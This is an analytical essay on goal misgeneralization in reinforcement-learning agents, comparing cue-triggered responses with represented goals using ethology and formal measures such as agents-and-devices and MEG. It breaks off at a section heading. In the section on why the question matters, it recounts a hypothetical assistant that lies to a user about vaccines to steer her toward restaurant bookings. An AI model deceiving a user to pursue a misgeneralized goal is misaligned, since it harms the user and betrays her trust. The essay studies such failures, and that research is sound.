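# Goal misgeneralization: a response to cues or the pursuit of a represented goal?

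## What goal misgeneralization is, and three ways to explain it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system, trained with a correct measure of success, stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. The standard example is from the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward by touching a coin, which during training is always at the far right, against a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) then put the coin in other places, and the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

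The agent may want to reach the right-hand end and have no interest in the coin, which is how an observer would naturally describe it. Or it may have no goal, only responses that certain features of the game trigger or steer. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, had the same doubt about whether a gull that sits on any rounded object in place of its egg has a goal. Their ways of resolving it have counterparts in work on artificial agents.

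### Reward, policy and distribution shift

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. In CoinRun, the agent receives 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a move. During training, the agent plays many levels, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network never receives the reward as an input unless the designers also supply it as an observation.

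The training distribution is the set of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between those situations and later ones, which are then called out-of-distribution. CoinRun generates levels with different layouts, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a series of moves. But in the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin (the intended goal) and reaching the right-hand end (a proxy for it) therefore required the same behaviour and earned the same reward.

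Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state this in general form in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Suppose two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. The training score gives no reason to prefer either, so which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or can be achieved more often.

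Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does well by that reward while doing something nobody intended. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized does badly by the reward that trained it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters had seen few harmful questions, the model may have learned to be informative without also learning to be harmless. However, OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault, and the case is not one of goal misgeneralization.

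Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone but replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past all the obstacles and accumulated penalties. The agent observed its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. It kept its skills but ended with a reward far below the 0 or 1 that a random or idle agent would usually have received.

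### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward out of distribution because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward the agent appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". They also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing how well goal-seeking and mere mechanism explain an agent's movements.

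Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system and sets two conditions. In the new setting, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other. The first condition excludes systems that could not have reached the intended goal anyway. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. They define its behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as performing the corresponding task well.

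Neither definition depends on what happens inside the agent. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model can meet their definition without representing a goal internally or desiring to pursue one. According to both papers, goal misgeneralization can also happen without mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve an objective it explicitly represents. So the word "goal" in the name describes behaviour, and reporting that an agent's goal has misgeneralized leaves open whether the agent has a goal.

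The same behaviour often fits more than one goal, too. Running to the end of a CoinRun level fits "move right", but it also fits "move to the tall wall", which Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to exclude. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where apples earn reward, monsters cost it, and shields protect against monsters. The training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always present. "Prefer shields to apples", "prefer shields to apples while there are monsters", and everything in between therefore did almost equally well. In longer episodes, the agent went on collecting more shields than it should after the monsters had gone, though not as many as an unconditional preference for shields would imply. The reported behaviour fits both a goal somewhere between those two preferences and a tendency to approach shields that the absence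 of monsters only partly weakens.

### Sign stimuli and fixed action patterns

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen developed the main concepts of classical ethology in the 1930s. They called the small part of a situation that releases a particular response, while the animal ignores the rest, a sign stimulus. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) gives the example of the domestic hen, which runs to rescue a chick when its distress call comes from behind a screen but ignores a chick struggling in plain view under a glass dome. The hen can see the chick under the dome, but the sight has no influence on this response.

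To explain such cases, Tinbergen proposed an innate releasing mechanism, a mechanism in the central nervous system that triggers one particular response when the right sign stimuli arrive. Lorenz compared it to a filter, or to a stored template that the nervous system compares with sensory input, as Ronacher recounts in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (2019). The response it triggers is a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped movement, typical of the species, that tends to run to completion once triggered. According to Brigandt's *The early theoretical development of Konrad Lorenz* (2004), Lorenz's early test for a fixed action pattern was whether the animal performs the movement in the same way even when another way would serve it better. *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* gives a later definition, which adds that motivation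 influences the movement but feedback hardly does.

Responses of this kind can add up to behaviour that looks purposeful. The digger wasp *Philanthus* hunts honey bees as food for its larvae. It flies from plant to plant until it sees something moving of about the right size, then hovers just downwind of it, even if the object is a fly or a stone on a thread. The wasp leaps only if the object smells of bee, and Tinbergen reports that it will seize a stick that experimenters have scented with bee. It does not sting the stick, because stinging requires a further stimulus, probably touch. The wasp usually ends up with a store of bees, although each step requires only its own cue.

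Lorenz and Tinbergen meant all this to apply to innate behaviour. Tinbergen wrote that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli. An animal under training, he wrote, reacts at first to the whole situation, including minute details, so the experimenter must keep varying everything except the one stimulus the animal is supposed to respond to. Lorenz, as Brigandt shows, went further than his contemporaries and held that experience never modifies an instinct. A reinforcement learning agent has no instincts in this sense, because training produced all its responses, and on the face of it this rules out the comparison.

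I do not need the strict division for the comparison to hold, and it was weaker than it looked.

Lorenz allowed that conditioning can create a releasing mechanism, even if the movement it releases is always innate. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, describes a male stickleback that had repeatedly met a female inside a glass test tube. When shown the empty tube, the fish was as likely as not to court it. Verplanck also reviewed the proposed marks of innate behaviour, including stereotypy, orderliness and resistance to change, and found learned behaviour that met most of them. The only remaining mark was that the behaviour appears at the first opportunity with no chance of earlier learning, which concerns the response's origin. The comparison with artificial agents instead concerns how a response is controlled, meaning which features it depends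 on and whether anything corrects it once it has begun.

### Three explanations and what they predict

A triggered response is an act that a cue sets off and that nothing corrects afterwards. On this explanation, the CoinRun agent has a repertoire of short acts, such as jumping when it sees a gap, which together happen to carry it rightwards. But the agent's network is feedforward, meaning that it computes each action from the current input, with no memory of earlier actions. It cannot continue a movement just because it has begun it, so a long triggered sequence would have to work like the wasp's hunt, in which each step produces the cue for the next.

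In a guided response, a currently present cue continuously steers the act, and the agent needs no internal record of the outcome. Ethologists distinguished early on between triggering an act and steering it. Nestling thrushes gape when something moves above eye level, but other features, such as which part of the object sticks out and is nearest, determine where they point their beaks. Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and modification of behaviour*, likewise treated orientation mechanisms separately because they determine a movement's direction as well as its timing.

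Guidance by a cue can be very effective. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. The main cue is light intensity, and the benefit is probably avoiding predators. Light stands in for safety much as the end of the level stands in for the coin. Okasha also reviews an older philosophical account on which a process is goal-directed if it reaches the same end from different starting points and compensates for disturbances. Steering by a cue can meet both conditions, so this flexibility is evidence against a triggered response but not against a guided one.

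The remaining explanation is a represented goal, an internal state that stands for an outcome and combines with information about the surroundings to select actions. This is close to what researchers in animal cognition mean by goal-directed behaviour. It requires less than mesa-optimization, because the state might select actions without searching through alternatives. The represented outcome may still be the wrong one. For example, a CoinRun agent could represent the right-hand end of the level and plan its way there, which would make its goal a proxy in the full sense.

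The explanations come apart when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest still.

| What changes | Triggered response | Guided response | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the target | Anything with the cue releases the act; a lifelike target without it does not | The agent steers by anything that carries the cue | A new look matters only if the agent no longer recognizes the target |
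| The point of the act, while it is under way | The act runs to its end | The act goes on while the cue is there and loses direction without it | The agent stops or changes course once it registers the change |
| The place of the target | The act keeps its old form and misses | The agent follows a cue it can sense, but fails at detours and hidden targets | The agent finds new routes, also to a target out of sight |
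| The worth of the outcome | No change until retraining | No change until retraining | The action falls off without further practice |
| The network's internal record | There is no record of the outcome to change; interference alters or spoils the release | A false signal of the cue's position shifts the steering, as moving the cue would | The agent heads for the new target by a suitable route |

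These predictions are for clean cases, and some rows distinguish between the explanations better than others. The look of the target is probably the weakest test, because an agent with a represented goal still has to recognize its target and may rely on one or two features to do so, just as a traveller who wants his own suitcase can take a stranger's similar-looking one. A change in the target's worth tests nothing unless the agent can detect it, and a fixed network without access to reward may not be able to. An agent could also combine the two mechanisms, choosing its destination by a represented goal and then steering toward a cue for the last stretch.

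### Why the answer matters

A system that represents a goal should find new ways to pursue it in new settings. The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* argues that a system with an explicit goal, and a process that optimizes for it, should reach that goal across a broad range of environments. Shah and colleagues give an invented example of the danger. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant has come to pursue restaurant bookings as a goal in itself. It tempts her with the food, then tells her falsely that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. It could do this even if its training had never rewarded lying about vaccines. An assistant that only responded to cues might keep proposing restaurants whenever someone mentioned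 a friend, but it would have no reason to invent an argument when she refused.

An agent that only responds to cues can still do harm. Following a partner could be a purely guided response, yet it made the agent paired with the anti-expert score well below a random one. But someone who has identified the cue behind such a failure can predict roughly where the agent will go wrong, and can vary the cue in training to stop the agent from relying on it. If the agent is pursuing a represented goal, the situations in which it has failed so far are a much poorer guide to what it will do next.

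## What it takes to ascribe a goal, and attempts to measure it

An observer who says that the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end may only mean that this description predicts where the agent will go. A psychologist who says that a rat presses a lever in order to get food usually means that the rat has learned what the lever does and presses it because it wants the food. The CoinRun agent easily meets the observer's standard, but its run past the coin does not show that it meets the psychologist's.

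### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of the observer's standard. He held that we may ascribe a goal to anything whose behaviour the "intentional stance" helps us to predict. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do that. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the thing's behaviour from its physical makeup.

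*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares intentional and mechanical descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Newtonian mechanics predicts the path of a falling stone directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, saying that it wants to win is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a long list of weights. Yet this network can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. An intentional description can therefore fit a system well even if the system only responds to cues.

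Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) argues against reading a goal into behaviour of this kind. His imaginary robot moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that it exists to destroy blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram on every visit and never at the projector. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens to its camera, it starts shooting at yellow things and does nothing to resist the lens or correct for it. Alexander compares restating the goal to fit these cases, as minimizing whatever currently registers as blue except holograms, to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

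Dennett could accept most of this. The goal predicted behavior well until the robot entered the room with the hologram, and from then on an observer should stop ascribing that goal to it. But he would not accept that the program already determined whether the robot had the goal while the goal still predicted everything the robot did.

The hologram test is also less decisive than it may seem. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai described another robot that behaves in the same way but does choose its actions for their consequences. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. This robot would also shoot uselessly at the hologram, because its model doesn't include projectors. A system that fails such a test may therefore have a goal and a false belief. To find out, an experimenter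 has to look at what the system can learn about the effects of its actions.

### Goals that help to cause behaviour

Experimental psychologists have dealt with this problem by testing for the belief and the desire separately. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), count an animal as acting on a goal only if its action depends on both a belief that the action brings about the outcome and a desire for that outcome. An animal that walks up to food may meet neither condition, because it may simply approach the sight of food. To test for the belief, an experimenter could make the food retreat when the animal approaches and come closer when it backs away. If the animal approached because it believed that doing so gets it food, it should learn to back away. The usual test for the desire is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the outcome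 worthless after training.

This caution has a long history in comparative psychology. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one could explain its behaviour, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Applied to artificial agents, the canon favours a response to cues over a represented goal when both fit the behaviour. Morgan denied that the simplicity of an explanation was a criterion of its truth, although people often treat his canon as a principle of simplicity. A long list of responses to cues can also be much less simple than one goal. Morgan later added that we can legitimately appeal to the higher faculty if we have independent evidence of it in the same animal.

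For a neural network, independent evidence of a goal would have to come from inside the network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who introduced the term mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, decide whether a system is an optimizer based only on its internal workings. It must search for ways to serve an internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the searching was done by its designer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that an optimizer uses in its search from its behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of doing whatever it does.

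They also imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When the doors are changed to blue, the agent heads for other red objects. Like the run past the coin, this behaviour would not show whether the agent searches for routes to red things or only steers by their colour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a somewhat broader definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models, which estimate the current state of the environment, predict how an action will change it, and predict the reward. At every step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates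 the total reward, and refines its plan. If the reward model has learned to recognize desirable outcomes reliably, it contains the agent's goals. Better predictions of the environment can do harm when the reward model is systematically wrong, because they let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes.

The CoinRun network has no such separate parts. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, but how far existing networks do this is, in their view, an open question. A represented goal, as the term is used here, requires a little less, since it need not involve predicting what a move will lead to.

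Recent work on goals in cognitive science clarifies what such a record would have to do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) says that goals control behaviour rationally and are compositional, meaning that they combine with each other and with knowledge of the world. Someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured will start to stretch after learning that stretching prevents injuries. A habit does not change in this way when the person learns something new, and a desire may never affect behaviour.

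Combining goals is different from combining the behaviours they produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows how to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and how to collect the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the large cheese, so that it misses both small ones. If the goals are combined first, the best route passes all three. This suggests an experiment on artificial agents. When both cues are present, an agent that has only learned two responses should blend them or switch between them, while an agent with goals it can combine should find the new route.

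Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, makes the opposition between cues and goals less sharp. It describes human values as influences on decisions that are built up by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. In the example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile activates a person's reward system and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Many such occasions form a "shard" that influences the person whenever similar circumstances come up. Turner and Pope's other example, recounted in *shard theory is it true for humans*, is a baby that likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it, and to model where it might be.

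That last step means that a shard can include a represented goal. Context determines when the shard is active, but once active it may guide the baby to a pouch that is out of sight. What triggers a behaviour is therefore a separate question from what steers it, as with the nestling thrushes. Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) extends the theory to AI and discusses whether a superhuman system would coherently optimize one thing or have a jumble of desires that different contexts activate. The extension relies on a similarity in how people and networks learn, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing on trained agents.

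A goal may also not be a distinct part of the system. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question the usual division between a neutral description of the world and an evaluation of it. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The goal then determines which distinctions the agent needs to draw. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as equivalent, but if she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. If networks learn in this way, an agent's goal would partly show in which experiences it distinguishes, and there might be no single internal state that represents only the goal.

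### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, whose outputs follow from a function that it is optimizing. They then ask which kind of description gives the observed behaviour the higher probability. Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an observer has recorded. The probability of τ under each kind of description is a weighted sum, or mixture:

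p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the agent mixture, R is a reward function the system might be pursuing, and η_agt(R) is its prior probability. In the device mixture, d is a rule that maps observations to actions, and η_dev(d) is its prior probability. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

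Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior of one half each, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). Because a long trajectory is very improbable under either mixture, the scores are the negative logarithms of p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ), and a lower score means a better prediction. If A is the agent mixture's score and D the device mixture's, the posterior probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)).

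Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves about a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions say that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. A device description is a table that gives the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell straight ahead. Lower scores indicate a better description. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scored 18.0 and the agent mixture 37.5. When it followed the walls, the scores were 20.1 and 45.6. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" described this behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls, which an observer might have ascribed to the triangle. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent mixture still scored better, with 72.0 against 83.5 for the device mixture.

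Langosco and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid. Their agent mixture includes the intended goal and every accessible square as possible goals, all with the same prior. An agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices are again tables, all with the same prior and the same allowance for error. A device can detect only whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

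Averaging over ε worsens a consistent agent's score very little. If there is one best move at each of T steps and the agent always takes it, the average is ∫(1 − ε)^T dε = 1/(T + 1). For 20 steps this adds ln 21, or about 3.0, to the score. Guessing at random among four moves would add 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7. Uncertainty about which square is the goal, and ties between equally good moves, add somewhat more to the consistent agent's score.

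The team generated four types of trajectory and obtained these scores:

| Type of trajectory | Agent score, −ln p_agt(τ) | Device score, −ln p_dev(τ) | Posterior probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution: shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
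| Robust: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization the scores differ by 15.9, and e^15.9 is about 8 million, so the odds are about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. Someone who initially thought devices a thousand times more likely than agents would still favour an agent by about 8,000 to 1. For the capability failure, a difference of 3 would give a posterior of 0.047. The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is consistent with the table rounding both scores to whole numbers.

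The capability failure also confirms that the logarithms are natural. These trajectories consist of up to 50 random moves, after which the policy is still lost unless it has reached the path it memorized by chance. Any particular sequence of 50 random choices among four moves has probability (1/4)^50, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3. The device mixture's score of 69 is therefore no better than guessing. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with scores of 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, compared with 138.6 for guessing. In both cases the posterior favours a device, although neither kind of description explains anything. The posterior only compares the two, and only the scores themselves show whether either description is any good.

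The result on goal misgeneralization is clear, but it is weaker evidence about real networks than the odds make it seem. Langosco and colleagues generated the trajectories with a shortest-path rule, so they showed only that the method recognizes behaviour that is goal-directed by construction. They did not apply it to the CoinRun network. They also note that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

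The devices also cannot register anything beyond the next cell, whereas the agent descriptions assume a system that knows the way to its goal from every square. A system that steered by a light visible across the whole grid would take nearly the shortest path to it in open space, and the method would count it as an agent because no device on the list can do the same. The method therefore separates purposeful-looking movement from simple local reactions, but it does not distinguish a system guided by a distant cue from one that represents a goal.

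One of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories shows how much the result depends on which hypotheses are included. The triangle first heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. When the list includes only agents that keep a single goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.1 and loses to the device mixture, which scores 64.5 (lower is better). When agents that occasionally switch goals are added, the agent mixture scores 30.3 on the same movements and wins easily.

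### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also begins with Dennett, but it does not use the devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much the hypothesis of a goal improves on random guessing.

To calculate it, one first chooses a utility function U, for example one that assigns +1 to getting some cheese and −1 to missing it. For every level of expected utility that a policy could attain, one then finds the most random policy that attains exactly that level. This makes the fewest assumptions about how the system behaves beyond how well it does, and it allows for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. Where the environment consists of a sequence of states and actions, these policies have a simple form. They choose action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(β Q_β(s, a)), where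 Q_β is a measure of the utility to expect after taking that action. The number β expresses how rational the system is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. If the system always has k actions to choose from, its goal-directedness is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the policy, π_β is the model of it, and the expectation is over what happens when π runs in the environment. The score is 0 for a policy that acts at random and highest for one that always takes a uniquely best action.

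In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese to its left or right and moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because a model with a negative β predicts avoidance just as well.

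As one would want, multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change the score, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot influence. If the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of such functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made an optimal policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward also fell, because an easier task provides less evidence that a system is trying to do it.

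The perfect mouse gets 0.69, the highest score its task allows, but MEG gives the same score to a table with two entries, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", which would produce the same behaviour. MEG also could not have distinguished the coin from the right-hand end during CoinRun training. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the measure applies only to the distribution of situations used to compute it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the system might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

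### A worked example: a corner or a rule

A small invented example illustrates the effect of an intervention and its limits. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of an open five-by-five grid, goes right along the bottom row, and then goes up to the top-right corner. It may be responding to cues, going right unless something blocks the way, in which case it goes up. Or it may be pursuing the goal of reaching the top-right corner by a shortest route, preferring right to up when both are equally good.

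Both explanations predict all eight moves. This depends on the preference for going right, because there are 70 shortest routes between the two corners. If the agent instead chose at random whenever right and up were equally good, it would take this route with probability 1/16, and observing the route would favour the rule by 16 to 1.

Now suppose the experimenter builds a wall above the bottom row, leaving a gap only at the left end, and starts the agent in the bottom-right corner. To get to the top-right corner, the agent must go four squares left, up through the gap and then right again. An agent following the rule would be stuck, since it can go neither right nor up from where it starts, and would go back if it strayed to the left. Allowing for some error, let each step to the left have a probability of 0.9 under the goal and 0.1 under the rule. Four steps left then have a probability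 of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under the goal and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 under the rule. If the two were equally likely before, the odds after the agent takes those steps are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the goal. A turn upwards at the gap would multiply the odds by a further nine.

A defender of the cue explanation can lengthen the rule so that the agent goes left when it can go neither right nor up. After a step left, it goes up if it can and left again if it cannot. In all other cases it follows the old rule. This longer rule needs only the agent's last move and the walls next to the agent, which is similar to the information available to Orseau and colleagues' devices. It predicts every move in both grids, so the advantage of 6,561 to 1 is gone.

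Whether adding clauses to the rule is legitimate depends on how heavily one penalizes the extra length. One of the priors that Orseau and colleagues discuss gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. If the goal and the original rule are equally long and the new clauses take up k bits, this prior favors the goal over the longer rule by 2^k to 1. That is only 8 to 1 when k is 3, but about 1,000 to 1 when k is 10. When k is more than about 12.7, the longer rule scores worse than the original, because the penalty exceeds the factor of 6,561 that the rule gained by fitting the four steps. Without any penalty for length, the goal and the longer rule score equally.

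"Reach the top-right corner" is a short description only if one already has a planner that can turn it into moves. The agents-and-devices method doesn't count the planner's length when it describes a system as an agent. If every possible computer program is allowed as a device, some devices consist of a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. The evidence for an agent then can't exceed a fixed limit, however long one observes the system.

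Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing computing time as well, which counts heavily against such disguised planners. But the penalty on devices may then be so large that everything looks like an agent, and they suggest compensating by counting the length of every goal twice. There is no obvious reason to choose two. In these terms, Morgan's canon is an extra penalty on goals, whatever their length.

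### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model may fit equally well. They also see a tension in MacDermott and colleagues' use of Dennett's account, which is a poor basis for measuring an underlying property because it allows several interpretations of the same system as long as each predicts successfully in its own context.

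Their main difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or it may be content to claim it and eat it later. If a goal can be described by a list of propositions, one can always add another and ask whether the system was pursuing the longer list. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment with the enlarged goal, for example, the reward treated all the goal squares alike, and an optimal policy went to the nearest ones. When the utility function was not fixed in advance, the measure gave a high score to the goal of reaching only those nearest squares. The behaviour fits both the narrow goal and the wide one, but the narrow goal scores higher because it is harder to achieve by accident.

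Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are less of a problem for MEG. They describe a mouse wandering at random in a grid without cheese, where no behaviour is better than any other at getting cheese, and a stone that cannot move. MEG gives both a score of 0. They object that 0 is also the highest score available in the empty grid, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, and an empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese. They say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

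The granularity problem needs a different answer. Rival descriptions of a goal usually lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the situation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. This is close to Heyes and Dickinson's requirement of a belief about what the action does. The definition also suggests how to find out which goal the mouse is pursuing. The experimenter can replace the cheddar with mozzarella, feed the mouse beforehand, or let it claim cheese that it cannot eat until the next day. Each change distinguishes between two of the goals that fitted the original behaviour.

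In the grid, an experimenter could build another dead end whose only exit leads down. An agent pursuing the goal would go down, but the lengthened rule has no clause that would send it there. Someone defending the rule could add one, but only after seeing the result. If both sides have to state their predictions before the test, each added clause follows a failed prediction, which counts against the rule however heavily one penalizes its length. The same applies to a goal that needs new exceptions after every experiment, as one ascribed to Alexander's blue-minimizing robot would.

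This does not fully solve the problem, because there will always be another distinction that no one has tested, and the observer decides which distinctions are worth testing. A claim about an agent's goal is therefore only as fine-grained as the experiments behind it. But once the observer has chosen a distinction, the agent's behaviour determines the result. This fits well with Amir and colleagues' account, in which an agent's goal consists partly in the differences to which it is indifferent. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how systems' behaviour develops in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is also a way of intervening.

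Some rival explanations predict the same behavior under every possible intervention on the environment. A sufficiently large table of responses could match a planner in every maze, and only examining the mechanism could tell them apart. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that even this would work, because different networks, or even different parts of one network, may implement the same goal in different ways. In support, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier may be to blame, although they think the reason is more fundamental. The networks never acted in an environment, so their "goal" was just to sort data points. The result casts more doubt on classifiers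 trained on raw weights than on those trained on activations, which other researchers have used.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment on mice that bears more directly on what a represented goal might look like. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found a neural correlate of how far a mouse had progressed through the structure of a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But a record of progress could still play part of the role of a represented goal if it combined with information about the surroundings to select the next action. Testing whether it does would again require an intervention, this time on the record itself.

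## Changing how the target looks

The target's appearance is the easiest thing for an experimenter to change. Ethologists did this in dummy experiments, where they showed an animal artificial models of an object and recorded its response to each. If two models differ in one feature and the animal responds to them differently, that feature influences the response. If the animal responds to both in the same way, it either cannot perceive the difference or does not use it for this response.

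### Sticklebacks, robins and gulls

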